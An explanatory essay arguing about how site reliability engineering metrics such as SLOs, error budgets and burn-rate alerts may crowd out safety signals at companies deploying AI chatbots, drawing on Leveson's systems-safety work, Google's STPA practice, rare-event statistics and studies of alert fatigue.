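# Why operational reliability metrics crowd out safety signals in organizations that deploy AI

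## How online services are monitored, and what crowding out means

Companies that offer AI models over the internet monitor them around the clock. Software records how many requests succeed, how long each one takes and how much computing it uses, and engineers respond within minutes when the figures worsen. These figures measure reliability, the degree to which a service does what its makers specified, such as staying available, responding quickly and avoiding errors. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from the whole system, including when every part works as specified. A chatbot that reliably answers every question within a second is still unsafe if it tells a few of its users to take a dangerous dose of a medicine.

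These companies also receive safety signals, which are signs of harm such as a conversation flagged by an automated monitor, a tester's doubts about a new model, a user's complaint, or an odd transcript that an employee comes across. According to the crowding-out argument, these signals often change nothing because the people who could act on them focus on the reliability figures and are rewarded for them. Judging that argument takes some knowledge of how engineers use those figures from day to day.

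### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

Many large online services run on the methods of site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google invented for its own products. Google's guide for managers, *Increasing Business Value with Better IT Operations*, presents SRE as a way to settle a long-standing conflict between developers, who want to add features quickly, and operations staff, who want few changes because any change can break something. Employers from banks to pizza delivery firms look for people trained in SRE, according to *What SRE Could Be* (Murphy, 2022). Murphy co-edited the 2016 book by Google engineers that gave the field most of its vocabulary. A completely rewritten edition, *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), came out in October and includes a chapter on safety engineering for outages in which no component fails. The older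 terms remain in use, and Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* page still links to the original chapter on objectives.

The basic unit of monitoring is the service level indicator, a carefully defined measurement of one aspect of the service, such as the share of requests that succeed or the time a response takes. Google's *Service Level Objectives* warns against relying on averages. In one of its examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take twenty times as long, and an alert based on the average would miss large changes in the slow group. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for an indicator over some period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. In a service level agreement, a company promises its customers a certain level of service and owes them something if it falls short.

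Setting the target at 100% is unwise. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that each further improvement in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and that users seldom notice the difference because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. An SLO therefore leaves some room for failure, called the error budget, which equals one minus the SLO. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an SLO of 99.9% permits 43.2 minutes of complete failure over that period.

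For a big service, counting requests makes more sense than counting minutes, since some part of the system is nearly always running. An AI chat service that handles 10 million conversations a day handles 300 million over 30 days. If each conversation counts as one request, a 99.9% SLO allows 300,000 of them to fail.

Developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget is left. When it runs out, releases stop and the team works on stability. Google's guide for managers describes a more gradual schedule, in which a team that normally releases twice a day drops to once a day after using half the month's budget, drops to once a week after three quarters, and stops when none is left. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a formal version. A team that has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks halts every change except security fixes and repairs of the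 highest priority, and disagreements go to the chief technology officer. Tying the budget to releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, by Thurgood's figure. But the policy works only if management lets operations staff stop a launch.

For some products, reliability can also be given a dollar value. Google gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue whose owners are considering raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The service would gain 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so the improvement is worthwhile if it costs less than that. It is hard to see how anyone could put a dollar value on a tester's unease about a new model with such a simple calculation.

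### From an error rate to a page at night

A team wants to learn of serious problems before its error budget runs out, without waking anyone for minor ones. The most obvious rule, sending an alert whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%, works badly. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows that a team using this rule could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore every one and still meet its SLO. Google's engineers judge alerting rules by precision, the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event, and recall, the share of significant events that trigger an alert. The ten-minute rule has high recall but low precision.

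Google's better rule uses the burn rate, which is how fast the service uses its budget relative to the rate that would exhaust it exactly at the end of the period. With a 99.9% SLO, a steady error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and the budget lasts the full 30 days. An error rate of 1.44% is a burn rate of 14.4, and the budget lasts about 50 hours. One hour at that rate uses 2% of the budget (14.4 of 720 hours). At this point Google recommends a page, an alert that interrupts an engineer at once, day or night. Slower losses are measured over longer windows, and the slowest produces only a ticket, a task for the next working day. For the service with 10 million conversations a day, the recommended thresholds are as follows.

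| Error rate | Lasting | Failed conversations | Share of the 30-day budget | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44% | 1 hour | 6,000 | 2% | Page |
| 0.6% | 6 hours | 15,000 | 5% | Page |
| 0.1% | 3 days | 30,000 | 10% | Ticket |

Larger failures set off the alert sooner. In a total outage, the hourly average passes 1.44% after about 52 seconds. The method depends on heavy traffic, though. A service with 10 requests an hour has a 30-day budget of seven failures, and a single failure, which may be meaningless, uses 13.9% of it.

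The page goes to the on-call engineer. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Pages take priority over almost all other work, including project work. Finding the cause of an incident, fixing the fault and finishing the follow-up takes six hours on average, so Google sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift.

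Google's engineers strictly limit alerts. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* says that every page should be urgent and require some action that a person can take. Outside narrow security audits, an engineer should never set an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird". Measurements that feed no dashboard and no alert are candidates for removal. The team that ran Bigtable, Google's large storage system, once received so many alerts that it spent much of its time sorting them and often missed the problems that did affect users. It temporarily relaxed its SLO and turned off email alerts, and used the time it saved to repair the underlying faults. The policy makes sense for outages, but a great many safety signals are things that seem a bit weird to one person and call for no obvious action.

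After a serious incident the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened, what caused it and what will prevent a repeat. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the usual triggers: downtime that users notice, loss of data, an engineer having to step in, a slow recovery, or a failure of the monitoring itself. The postmortem is blameless. Its writers look for the conditions that led to mistakes and do not accuse anyone, because staff who fear punishment hide problems. Google took the idea from health care and aviation. Thurgood's policy adds a numerical trigger, requiring a postmortem when one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, which is 56,000 failed conversations for the example service. Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for a postmortem, including an engineer worried about harm, but no threshold for harm requires the team to write one.

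### What AI services add

AI services are monitored in the same ways, and they also produce further telemetry, the measurements that a running system reports about itself automatically. Most of it concerns tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Time to first token is the wait between sending a question and seeing the answer begin. Tokens per second is the speed at which the rest arrives; a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token writes 50 a second. Accelerator use shows how busy the specialized chips are, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Cost per request depends mostly on the number of tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a conversation of 3,000 tokens costs 0.6 cents, and 10 million such conversations a day cost $60,000. An engineer who shortens the average conversation by a tenth saves $6,000 a day and can cite that figure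 in a performance review.

Robertson and Kosinski (2025), in *What is AI observability?*, an IBM guide updated in June 2026, list token use, model drift and response quality as the core measurements for AI systems. Drift means that a model's behaviour gradually gets worse as the real-world data it receives changes. Quality includes how often a model makes things up and whether its answers are true, so the industry does not limit itself to measuring speed and cost. However, they add that checking factual accuracy often takes outside validation and human oversight. A server can time 10 million answers a day at almost no cost, but having people check that many would be too expensive for any organization.

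OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, a draft industry standard, has the same emphasis on operations. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software reports telemetry. The draft defines seven metrics. One counts tokens, and where a provider distinguishes the tokens it used from those it billed, the software must report the billed ones. The other six are durations: the length of a whole operation or request, the wait for the first piece of output, and the time per later piece, measured from either the customer's side or the server's. The draft also provides for labelling errors, such as a timeout or an invalid security certificate, but none of the seven metrics measures whether an answer was true or whether it hurt anyone. The project may add more metrics as it develops the standard, and companies are free to measure whatever else they like,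 but the draft shows which quantities engineers could agree on early.

The dangerous medical answer would look normal in these figures. The first token arrives promptly, the rest follows at normal speed, the cost is ordinary and the server reports success. Google's engineers count a response with the wrong content as an error even when the server marks it as successful, but they say only end-to-end tests can detect it. They also want every team to track correctness. Yet Google says that meeting a target for correctness is "usually not an SRE responsibility", because wrong answers tend to come from the data in a system and not from the machinery that serves it. That division of labour is reasonable for a storage service or a map, but in an AI service much of the danger lies in the content of the answers, for which the on-call engineers are usually not responsible.

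### The argument in four premises

The case that reliability metrics displace safety signals rests on four claims:

1. Companies measure reliability far better than they measure safety.
2. Attention and reward follow measurement.
3. Warnings that nobody heeds, and that no disaster follows, come to seem normal.
4. Safety signals therefore lose when people make decisions, above all decisions about launches.

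Google's engineers list several effects of a service failure, including harm to users, lost trust, lost revenue and bad press, and acknowledge that some of these are "very hard to measure". To keep the problem manageable, they concentrate on unplanned downtime. That is a fair measure for search and email, the services they had in mind, but it leaves a gap when applied to an AI service. If one in 100,000 conversations on the example service did serious harm, 100 people would be harmed each day. Even if the monitoring system recognized every case and counted it as a failed request, the total over 30 days would be 3,000, or 1% of the error budget, and none of the alerts in the table above would go off.

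The stated purpose of these tools supports the claim about attention. Thurgood calls the error budget a mechanism for "diverting attention to stability", and Google advises teams to drop any SLO that they can never use to win an argument about priorities. Incentive theory addresses whether measurement also draws attention when nobody designed it to. Murphy's experience suggests that the claim needs qualification. Executives' interest follows a sawtooth pattern, in which they pour resources into reliability during an outage and lose interest once it ends, although the dashboards run the whole time. Murphy argues that if reliability really came first, it would win every discussion of priorities, but it often loses to new features. Good measurement therefore does not guarantee attention, and in some cases where reliability seems to displace safety, the push for new products may be displacing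 both.

An SLO is an agreement to tolerate errors up to a limit that people set in advance and can defend, and the claim about warnings is not a complaint about that tolerance. Sociologists use the phrase "normalization of deviance" for a different process, in which people come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed so far, and the limit moves without anyone deciding to move it. The two can still overlap in practice. As Murphy observes, an error that the SLO permits a team to ignore may contribute to a later outage, and the framework offers no way to prioritize such errors.

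In a launch review, a reliability engineer can state how much error budget is left and cite a rule for what happens at zero, while a colleague with three odd transcripts has no number or rule to cite. It seems likely that the engineer will have more influence on the decision, but SRE practice also offers counterexamples. Google compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. If profile pictures fail to load, engineers fix the problem and leave the service up. If one user can see another's private contacts, they should consider taking the whole service down, even though nothing would hurt its availability figures more. Thurgood's policy likewise allows security fixes during a release freeze. Engineers trained in SRE do give up reliability to protect users when the harm is plain and everyone recognizes it. If safety signals are crowded out, this probably happens when the harm is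 less clear.

### What counts as crowding out

Crowding out means that the attention or effort given to safety falls because of the attention or reward attached to other measures. This implies that if those measures had mattered less, with everything else unchanged, the safety signal would have received more attention. People also use the term loosely for any company with good uptime and poor safety, but testing the argument requires the stricter definition. A company with fifty charts of response times and one of harmful answers has an imbalance, but the charts alone don't show crowding out, because the extra response-time charts may take up nobody's attention.

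Suppose a user of the example service reports that the chatbot encouraged a dangerous fast, and by the end of the month the company has done nothing. Several different sequences of events could have led to this.

In one case, work on slow response times crowds out the complaint. An engineer with the authority to act opens the complaint but never returns to it, spending the month on response times because those set off pages and count toward a bonus.

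In another, managers read the complaint, estimate how often such conversations occur and decide to carry on as before. The decision may be bad, even indefensible, but the managers did pay attention. Their mistake, if they made one, was in how they weighed harm against benefit. A record naming who made the decision would be evidence for this explanation, and the remedy would be to change who makes such decisions and under what constraints.

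If the user instead follows the advice, falls ill and tells no one, and no monitor flags the conversation, the organization has no signal to neglect. Even an organization that cared only about safety would miss the harm unless it had built a better detector.

In other cases, a complaint arrives, but a contractor files it in a support queue that no one with authority reads. The remedy is to route complaints from that queue to someone who can act on them. Putting less emphasis on response times would not help.

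From outside, all of these explanations look alike because in each case there is harm and no response, so a published account of an incident seldom shows by itself which one applies. The explanations can also overlap. A detector may be missing because, a year earlier, managers moved its builders to a project on response times. A team may have deleted the relevant data under the rule that measurements without a dashboard or an alert are candidates for removal. Managers may accept a risk after a meeting in which forty slides dealt with launch readiness and one with harm. In such cases, crowding out happened before the incident, and showing it requires finding the earlier decision and the pressure behind it.

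The strongest evidence of crowding out would be a change over time. Reviewers at the example service might take two days to read flagged conversations in quiet weeks and nine days in weeks with many outages, with the delay shrinking again when the outages stopped. A missing detector or a settled policy of accepting the risk would not easily explain that pattern. A nine-day delay every week would suggest that the company had hired too few reviewers, and the next step would be to find out what it had spent the money on instead.

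## Why a reliable system can be unsafe

The chatbot that encouraged a dangerous fast could have met every reliability target its engineers had set. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and spacecraft, has long argued that engineers confuse reliability with safety. If she is right, making the chatbot more reliable would not have protected the user who fasted.

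### Meeting the specification

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is any event that causes an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The loss can be a death, an injury, destroyed equipment, a failed mission or lost information.

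Engineers judge reliability against a specification, while safety depends on what happens to people and property. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. Failure in this sense means not meeting a specification, so a chatbot whose specification never mentions fasting cannot fail when it gives advice about fasting.

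An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious electrical signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that engineers cannot establish it by checking parts one at a time.

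Even when the whole system does its job, it can be unsafe. A chemical plant can produce chemicals without interruption while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. Leveson separates the plant's mission, making chemicals, from the constraints on how it may do so, such as not poisoning anyone. Availability and response time measure how well an AI service carries out its mission.

If the company writes the constraints into the specification, a dangerous answer counts as a failure, and a perfectly reliable chatbot avoids the harms the company foresaw. Leveson thinks the unforeseen harms are the main problem. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson reports examining hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years and finding that all of them involved flawed requirements rather than programmers wrongly implementing correct, complete and safe ones. That finding deserves some caution,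 since an investigator who looks hard enough can describe almost any mistake as a missing requirement. Still, people ask chatbots about nearly everything, and a specification can only rule out what its writers thought of.

### Two chatbots and a monitor

Suppose that a medical chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, as in the earlier example, and that one answer in 100,000 recommends a dangerous dose. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would deliver 270,000 more answers over 30 days. Two or three of those would be dangerous, so the more reliable service would be slightly less safe.

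A chatbot that recommends films would be unreliable but safe if it were down a fifth of the time. It would use 200 times the error budget of a 99.9% SLO, but its users would just pick a film themselves. Safety also depends on what people use the service for. If diabetics relied on the same software to remind them to take insulin, an outage could put someone in hospital. Leveson's column gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but more dangerous to fire in the mall.

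Making a system more reliable can also make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher. Engineers face a similar trade-off when something goes wrong in operation, between putting the system in a safe state and keeping it running at greater risk.

An AI company faces that choice whenever a safeguard is slow. Suppose the medical chatbot passes every answer through a filter that times out on 0.05% of conversations. If the company withholds those answers, 150,000 conversations fail over 30 days, using half its error budget. If it sends them unfiltered, it uses none of the budget, but 150,000 unchecked answers reach users. An engineer judged only on availability has a good reason to send them. The crowding-out argument is most plausible in cases like this, where skipping a safeguard improves the reliability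 metric.

Leveson distinguishes a failure to meet requirements from a hazard, but makes an exception for a system whose only goal is safety. A monitor that scans conversations for signs of danger comes close to being such a system. It protects no one while it is down, so its uptime is a safety metric and an outage justifies waking an engineer.

Such a monitor needs to recognize dangerous conversations as well as stay running. The example service has 3,000 dangerous conversations over 30 days, so a monitor that is down 1% of the time misses about 30. If it recognizes only half of the dangerous conversations it examines, it misses another 1,485, which its uptime chart doesn't show.

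### Error budgets of zero

Some of the people who built SRE now accept that error budgets, its central tool, have limits. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that Google's products now have "error budgets of zero" for losses that must never occur, namely privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations. Treynor Sloss invented SRE, which gives this view some weight.

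A team with a budget of zero can't use burn-rate alerts, because calculating the burn rate would mean dividing by zero. The first loss exceeds the budget, so the team needs a warning before any loss occurs.

A zero budget also conflicts with Google's own advice against targets of 100%. Two Google engineers discuss this conflict in the company's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Klein says that every loss on a team's list is unacceptable by definition, but that the team still ranks the remedies by cost and does some "horse trading". Snover contrasts this with the stricter approach at MIT, meant for nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to deal with every problem they find. At Google, then, a zero budget is a serious aim, but it doesn't oblige the company to meet it regardless of cost.

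Google turned to Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), for the warning. Engineers commonly explain an outage as a chain of events, such as a bug combining with a missing limit to take down thousands of servers. This leads them to repair whichever part broke. The starting point is also arbitrary, since the chain could begin with the bug, with the decision to remove the limit, or with whoever first automated the task.

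STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and a way to observe its condition. According to Leveson's column, unsafe actions most often come from a wrong model. For example, a pilot who doesn't realize that the aircraft has stalled will not do what is needed to recover.

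The matching method of analysis is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Google first used in 2020. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe four steps, all of which a team can do on paper:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which conditions of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
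3. List the circumstances in which each action, or its absence, would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each of those unsafe actions could come about.

STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four types. Klein and colleagues illustrate them with an engineer who can return a faulty service to its previous version.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take a necessary action | The service is returning errors and the engineer leaves the new version running |
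| The controller takes a wrong or inadequate action | The engineer restores the old version although the new one works well |
| The controller acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer restores the old version long after the errors began |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The engineer keeps the old version in place after it starts returning errors too |

An unsafe action puts the system into a hazard state, a condition that will lead to a loss if circumstances turn unfavourable. A hazard state can last for weeks without visible effect, for example when there is a bug in code that nobody has run yet, or when an alert goes to an address that nobody reads. Falzone and Treynor Sloss find the idea useful because engineers do not have to predict the exact event that causes an accident if they can notice the hazard state and get the system out of it in time.

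### The quota incident

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with an outage at Google in 2021. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer received wrong data about a critical service, so although its arithmetic was right, it calculated a quota far below what the service was using.

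Google's engineers had prepared for this kind of mistake by having the system delay each quota reduction for several weeks, so that someone could step in if the new quota was wrong. However, the system never notified anyone of a pending reduction. After the delay, it applied the new quota, and a significant outage followed.

In STPA's terms, the rightsizer took a wrong action when it set a quota below the service's needs. The people who could have cancelled the reduction then failed to take a necessary action, because they didn't know the reduction was pending. The system was in a hazard state throughout the weeks of delay, but the service still had its old quota, so the pending cut would have caused no errors and used none of the error budget.

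Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that engineers had paid a lot of attention to the control path, which calculated each new quota and sent the command to apply it. They understood the feedback path less well. It measured current usage by combining results from several data collectors under complicated rules. Google's engineers have since found the same imbalance in other systems, and Snover says on the podcast that they often find feedback mechanisms broken. This is probably because a faulty command tends to produce a visible result, whereas faulty feedback produces an ordinary-looking number, such as a low usage figure that could belong to a quiet service.

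An outage on 14 December 2020 followed a very similar course. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes Google's report. While moving to a new quota system in October, engineers left parts of the old one in place, which wrongly reported zero usage for the service that handles user identities. When a grace period ended, automated systems cut the service's quota, the account database could no longer accept updates, and people could not log in to Gmail or YouTube for about an hour. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but none covered a reported load of zero for a single service. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give a different year for the outage they describe, and it is unclear whether it is the same event.

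The 2020 report also includes an example of choosing safety over reliability. For security reasons, the identity service rejects requests when it detects outdated data. If it had kept accepting them, more people might have stayed logged in, but it would have risked letting in someone who should have been kept out.

The quota incident only partly supports Leveson's argument. The rightsizer worked as designed, but the usage data were wrong, so something in the system had malfunctioned. The loss was also an outage, which reliability monitoring is meant to detect, and eventually did. If the hidden condition had led to harmful answers instead, the service could have kept reporting success indefinitely.

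Klein and colleagues have a cleaner example from Google Maps, in which no component failed. A planned program would compare each new list of road closures with the previous list and add any changes to the map. If it failed to add a closure, that closure would be on both lists at the next comparison, so the program would not add it then either, and the map would keep sending drivers down a closed street. In the podcast, Klein says that everyone had approved the design before the team applied STPA. Five engineers then spent about 27 hours on the analysis and repairs and found seven flaws, three of them in the first hour and a half. Because they had not yet built the program, they could fix the flaws by rewriting the design document.

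This is better evidence than the quota incident, where hindsight makes the danger look obvious. But it comes from engineers who promote the method inside Google, and no second team spent the same 27 hours on an ordinary design review for comparison.

Neither case shows reliability metrics crowding out a warning. In 2021 no engineer knew about the pending reduction, so none could have set it aside to work on response times. Safety signals are a form of feedback, and if companies neglect feedback paths even when their own uptime is at risk, some warnings about harm will be lost even when nothing competes with them for attention. Earlier pressure to perfect the quota calculation may have left too little time for the usage data, but Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say so.

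### What safety work can borrow from SRE

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to AI. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart, such as harmful and harmless text. Kroll and colleagues object that AI developers treat good scores on tests of bias, toxicity or alignment as if they established safety. Such scores describe the model, which is only one component of a system, while harm depends on who uses the model and for what. For example, a more accurate image classifier can make a surveillance system more oppressive.

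One example is a model that American health care providers used to find patients who needed extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

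Despite this criticism, Kroll and colleagues hold up SRE as an example to follow because of its organizational discipline. Large online platforms stay up although they are complicated and change constantly, and Kroll and colleagues see this as a sign that established safety methods can work for software. SRE teams decide in advance which losses they want to avoid, pass information about risk to people who can act on it, and make it acceptable to delay a launch when a service crosses a threshold.

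Kroll and colleagues also note that SRE accepts "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid the defined losses altogether. They blur this distinction once, when they describe safe operations as "non-failing", but they state outright in their conclusion that reliability is not safety.

Google's SRE textbook says that an error budget removes the politics from negotiations between reliability engineers and product developers. Kroll and colleagues argue that it works by moving the politics to an earlier stage, when leaders commit to valuing a reputation for reliability over the next launch. Leaders can often still override the budget, but SRE culture deliberately makes this difficult and requires a postmortem.

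A company has its own reasons to make such a commitment about downtime and data loss, because both drive customers away. Kroll and colleagues doubt that it will make one about safety where safety conflicts with both its short-term and its long-term interests. In those cases they expect the pressure to come from outside the company, for example through regulation. If they are right, companies could copy SRE's tools into safety work quite easily but might lack the motive that makes those tools effective.

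Reliability work does build habits that safety needs. A company that cannot restore yesterday's software within minutes cannot quickly withdraw a harmful model either. Teams that rehearse failures and write blameless postmortems already have practice in investigating mistakes. Kroll and colleagues cite an informal study by some of the creators of site reliability engineering (SRE), who asked Google staff with experience in safety-critical industries what those industries had in common with SRE. Preparing for disasters and learning from postmortems were among the similarities. This is modest evidence of a real overlap, since the people asking had helped to create SRE.

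Sociologists made a broader version of this case in studies of "high reliability organizations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that other organizations should copy many of these habits but object to calling them a culture of reliability. The sociologists observed the carriers in peacetime, when the main goal was to launch and land aircraft safely and the navy could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. In wartime, other goals compete with safety, as they probably do at a company racing to release its next model.

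Dulac and colleagues also point out that operators sometimes prevent an accident by breaking the prescribed procedure. Strictly speaking, these operators are unreliable but safe, though sociologists have praised them as reliable. An engineer who took a healthy-looking chatbot offline because of three odd transcripts might be another example. With a 99.9% SLO, the shutdown would use up the month's error budget in 44 minutes.

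## Why harm is harder to measure than downtime

An engineer who finds three odd transcripts cannot easily tell how many more there are. The first premise of the crowding-out argument is that companies measure reliability far better than safety, and simple arithmetic largely supports it for rare harms.

### Waiting for a rare event

The example service handles 10 million conversations a day, or about 6,900 a minute. If 1% of its answers are normally slow, a typical minute has about 69 slow ones, and chance moves that number up or down by about eight. A faulty release that doubles the share adds another 69, so the change stands out within a minute or two.

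At a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, a harm that occurs once in a million conversations occurs about ten times a day. If reviewers read a random 0.1% of conversations, they read 10,000 a day and find a case once every 100 days on average. About 1,000 cases occur in that time. There is a 37% chance that the reviewers find none in the first 100 days, and a 5% chance that they find none in the first 300.

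A sample with no harmful conversations is only weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if n reviewed conversations include no harmful ones, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which there is a 5% chance that all n conversations are harmless. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

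After a month without finding a case of serious harm, the reviewers have read 300,000 conversations and can rule out only rates above one in 100,000. Serious harm could still have occurred in up to 100 conversations a day, or 3,000 over the month. A manager could truthfully tell the board that reviewers found nothing all month even if that many harms had occurred.

Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.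 The proof takes longer as the cars become safer, because there are fewer deaths to count.

AI companies often want to know whether a new model is more harmful than the last one. If the rate of harm doubles from one to two per million conversations, a review of 8 million will find about 16 cases instead of 8. A company that treats 13 or more cases as evidence of a rise will be wrong about 6% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and will detect a real doubling about 81% of the time. These figures assume that the company knows the old rate exactly, and the comparison is less reliable if it doesn't. Much smaller samples make it hard to distinguish a doubling from chance. But at 10,000 reviews a day, reviewing 8 million conversations takes 800 days, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

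More common harms are much easier to count, as the same calculation shows for other rates.

| Harm occurs once in | Harms per day | Average wait for a reviewed case | Time to confirm a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 10,000 | 2.4 hours | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 day | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 days | 80 days |
| 1 million | 10 | 100 days | 800 days |

A company can also avoid the wait by writing difficult conversations itself and testing the model on them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes such tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which the company built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such tests can show that a new model handles a dangerous conversation better than the old one, but they can't show how often dangerous conversations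 happen or reveal a danger that the test writers never thought of.

### Ten thousand false flags

Even a very accurate automated monitor that reads every conversation, rather than a sample, would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an ordinary day with 10 million conversations, 10 of them harmful, it would catch 9.9 of the harmful ones on average and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be real, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by a million to one. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, the company would need more than 40 full-time reviewers to find about ten cases a day.

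Outage alerts mostly avoid this problem because engineers can count errors without investigating each one. A single timeout means little, but 6,000 in an hour mean something is broken.

If a second monitor were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the false flags to about ten a day while keeping almost all the real ones. But two monitors are likely to wrongly flag the same conversations, such as a novelist's questions about a poisoning scene, so the gain would be smaller.

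People who receive too many pointless alerts stop responding to them, an effect known as alert fatigue. Some of the best measurements of it come from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinics' record system issued about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

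Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. Clinicians may get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may grow used to an alert and stop noticing it. The results fit the first explanation, overload, better. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder they received per visit, and by another 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Their responses to six newly introduced reminders did not fade over the following months, and the number of patients they saw made no difference.

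These are correlations, and one was in the opposite direction. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more of the reminders. A low acceptance rate also doesn't prove that clinicians missed real dangers, since they often have good reasons to override a warning. Still, the study suggests that sending fewer and less repetitive alerts would help more than changing how existing alerts look. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, describes a hospital that tried something similar. Its system had issued an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to issue 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted more of them. Even before the redesign, about four in every 48 alerts mattered, a far higher proportion than one in a thousand.

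Alert fatigue is a different mechanism from crowding out by reliability metrics. The clinicians' alerts competed with other alerts about patients' health, not with figures for speed or cost. A safety team facing 10,000 flags a day would have the same trouble in a company that never measured its uptime.

### What counts as a case

Harm is harder to identify than a timeout because it can depend on who the user is. Going without food for a day is safe for most healthy adults but dangerous for some diabetics. If a chatbot encourages a user to fast, the transcript may not show which kind of user it was, so two careful reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether the advice was dangerous.

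Such disagreements make a real change harder to detect. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain that drug studies may define safety outcomes less precisely than benefits, and that random labelling errors tend to make a real effect look smaller. Suppose reviewers at the example service recognize only half of the harmful conversations and mislabel one harmless conversation in a million as harmful. When the true rate doubles from one to two per million, the recorded rate rises by only a third, from 1.5 to 2. Confirming that rise takes about 41 million reviews, or 11 years' work, instead of 8 million.

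Other errors bias the figures in one direction. Hammad and colleagues describe how patients under closer observation can appear to suffer more side effects because doctors find more of them. Similarly, a company that improves its monitor will record more harm even if the service has not changed. An executive comparing quarterly charts could mistake better detection for a worse product, which gives the safety team a reason not to search too thoroughly for harm. Uptime figures seldom have this problem, since the software already counts nearly every failed request.

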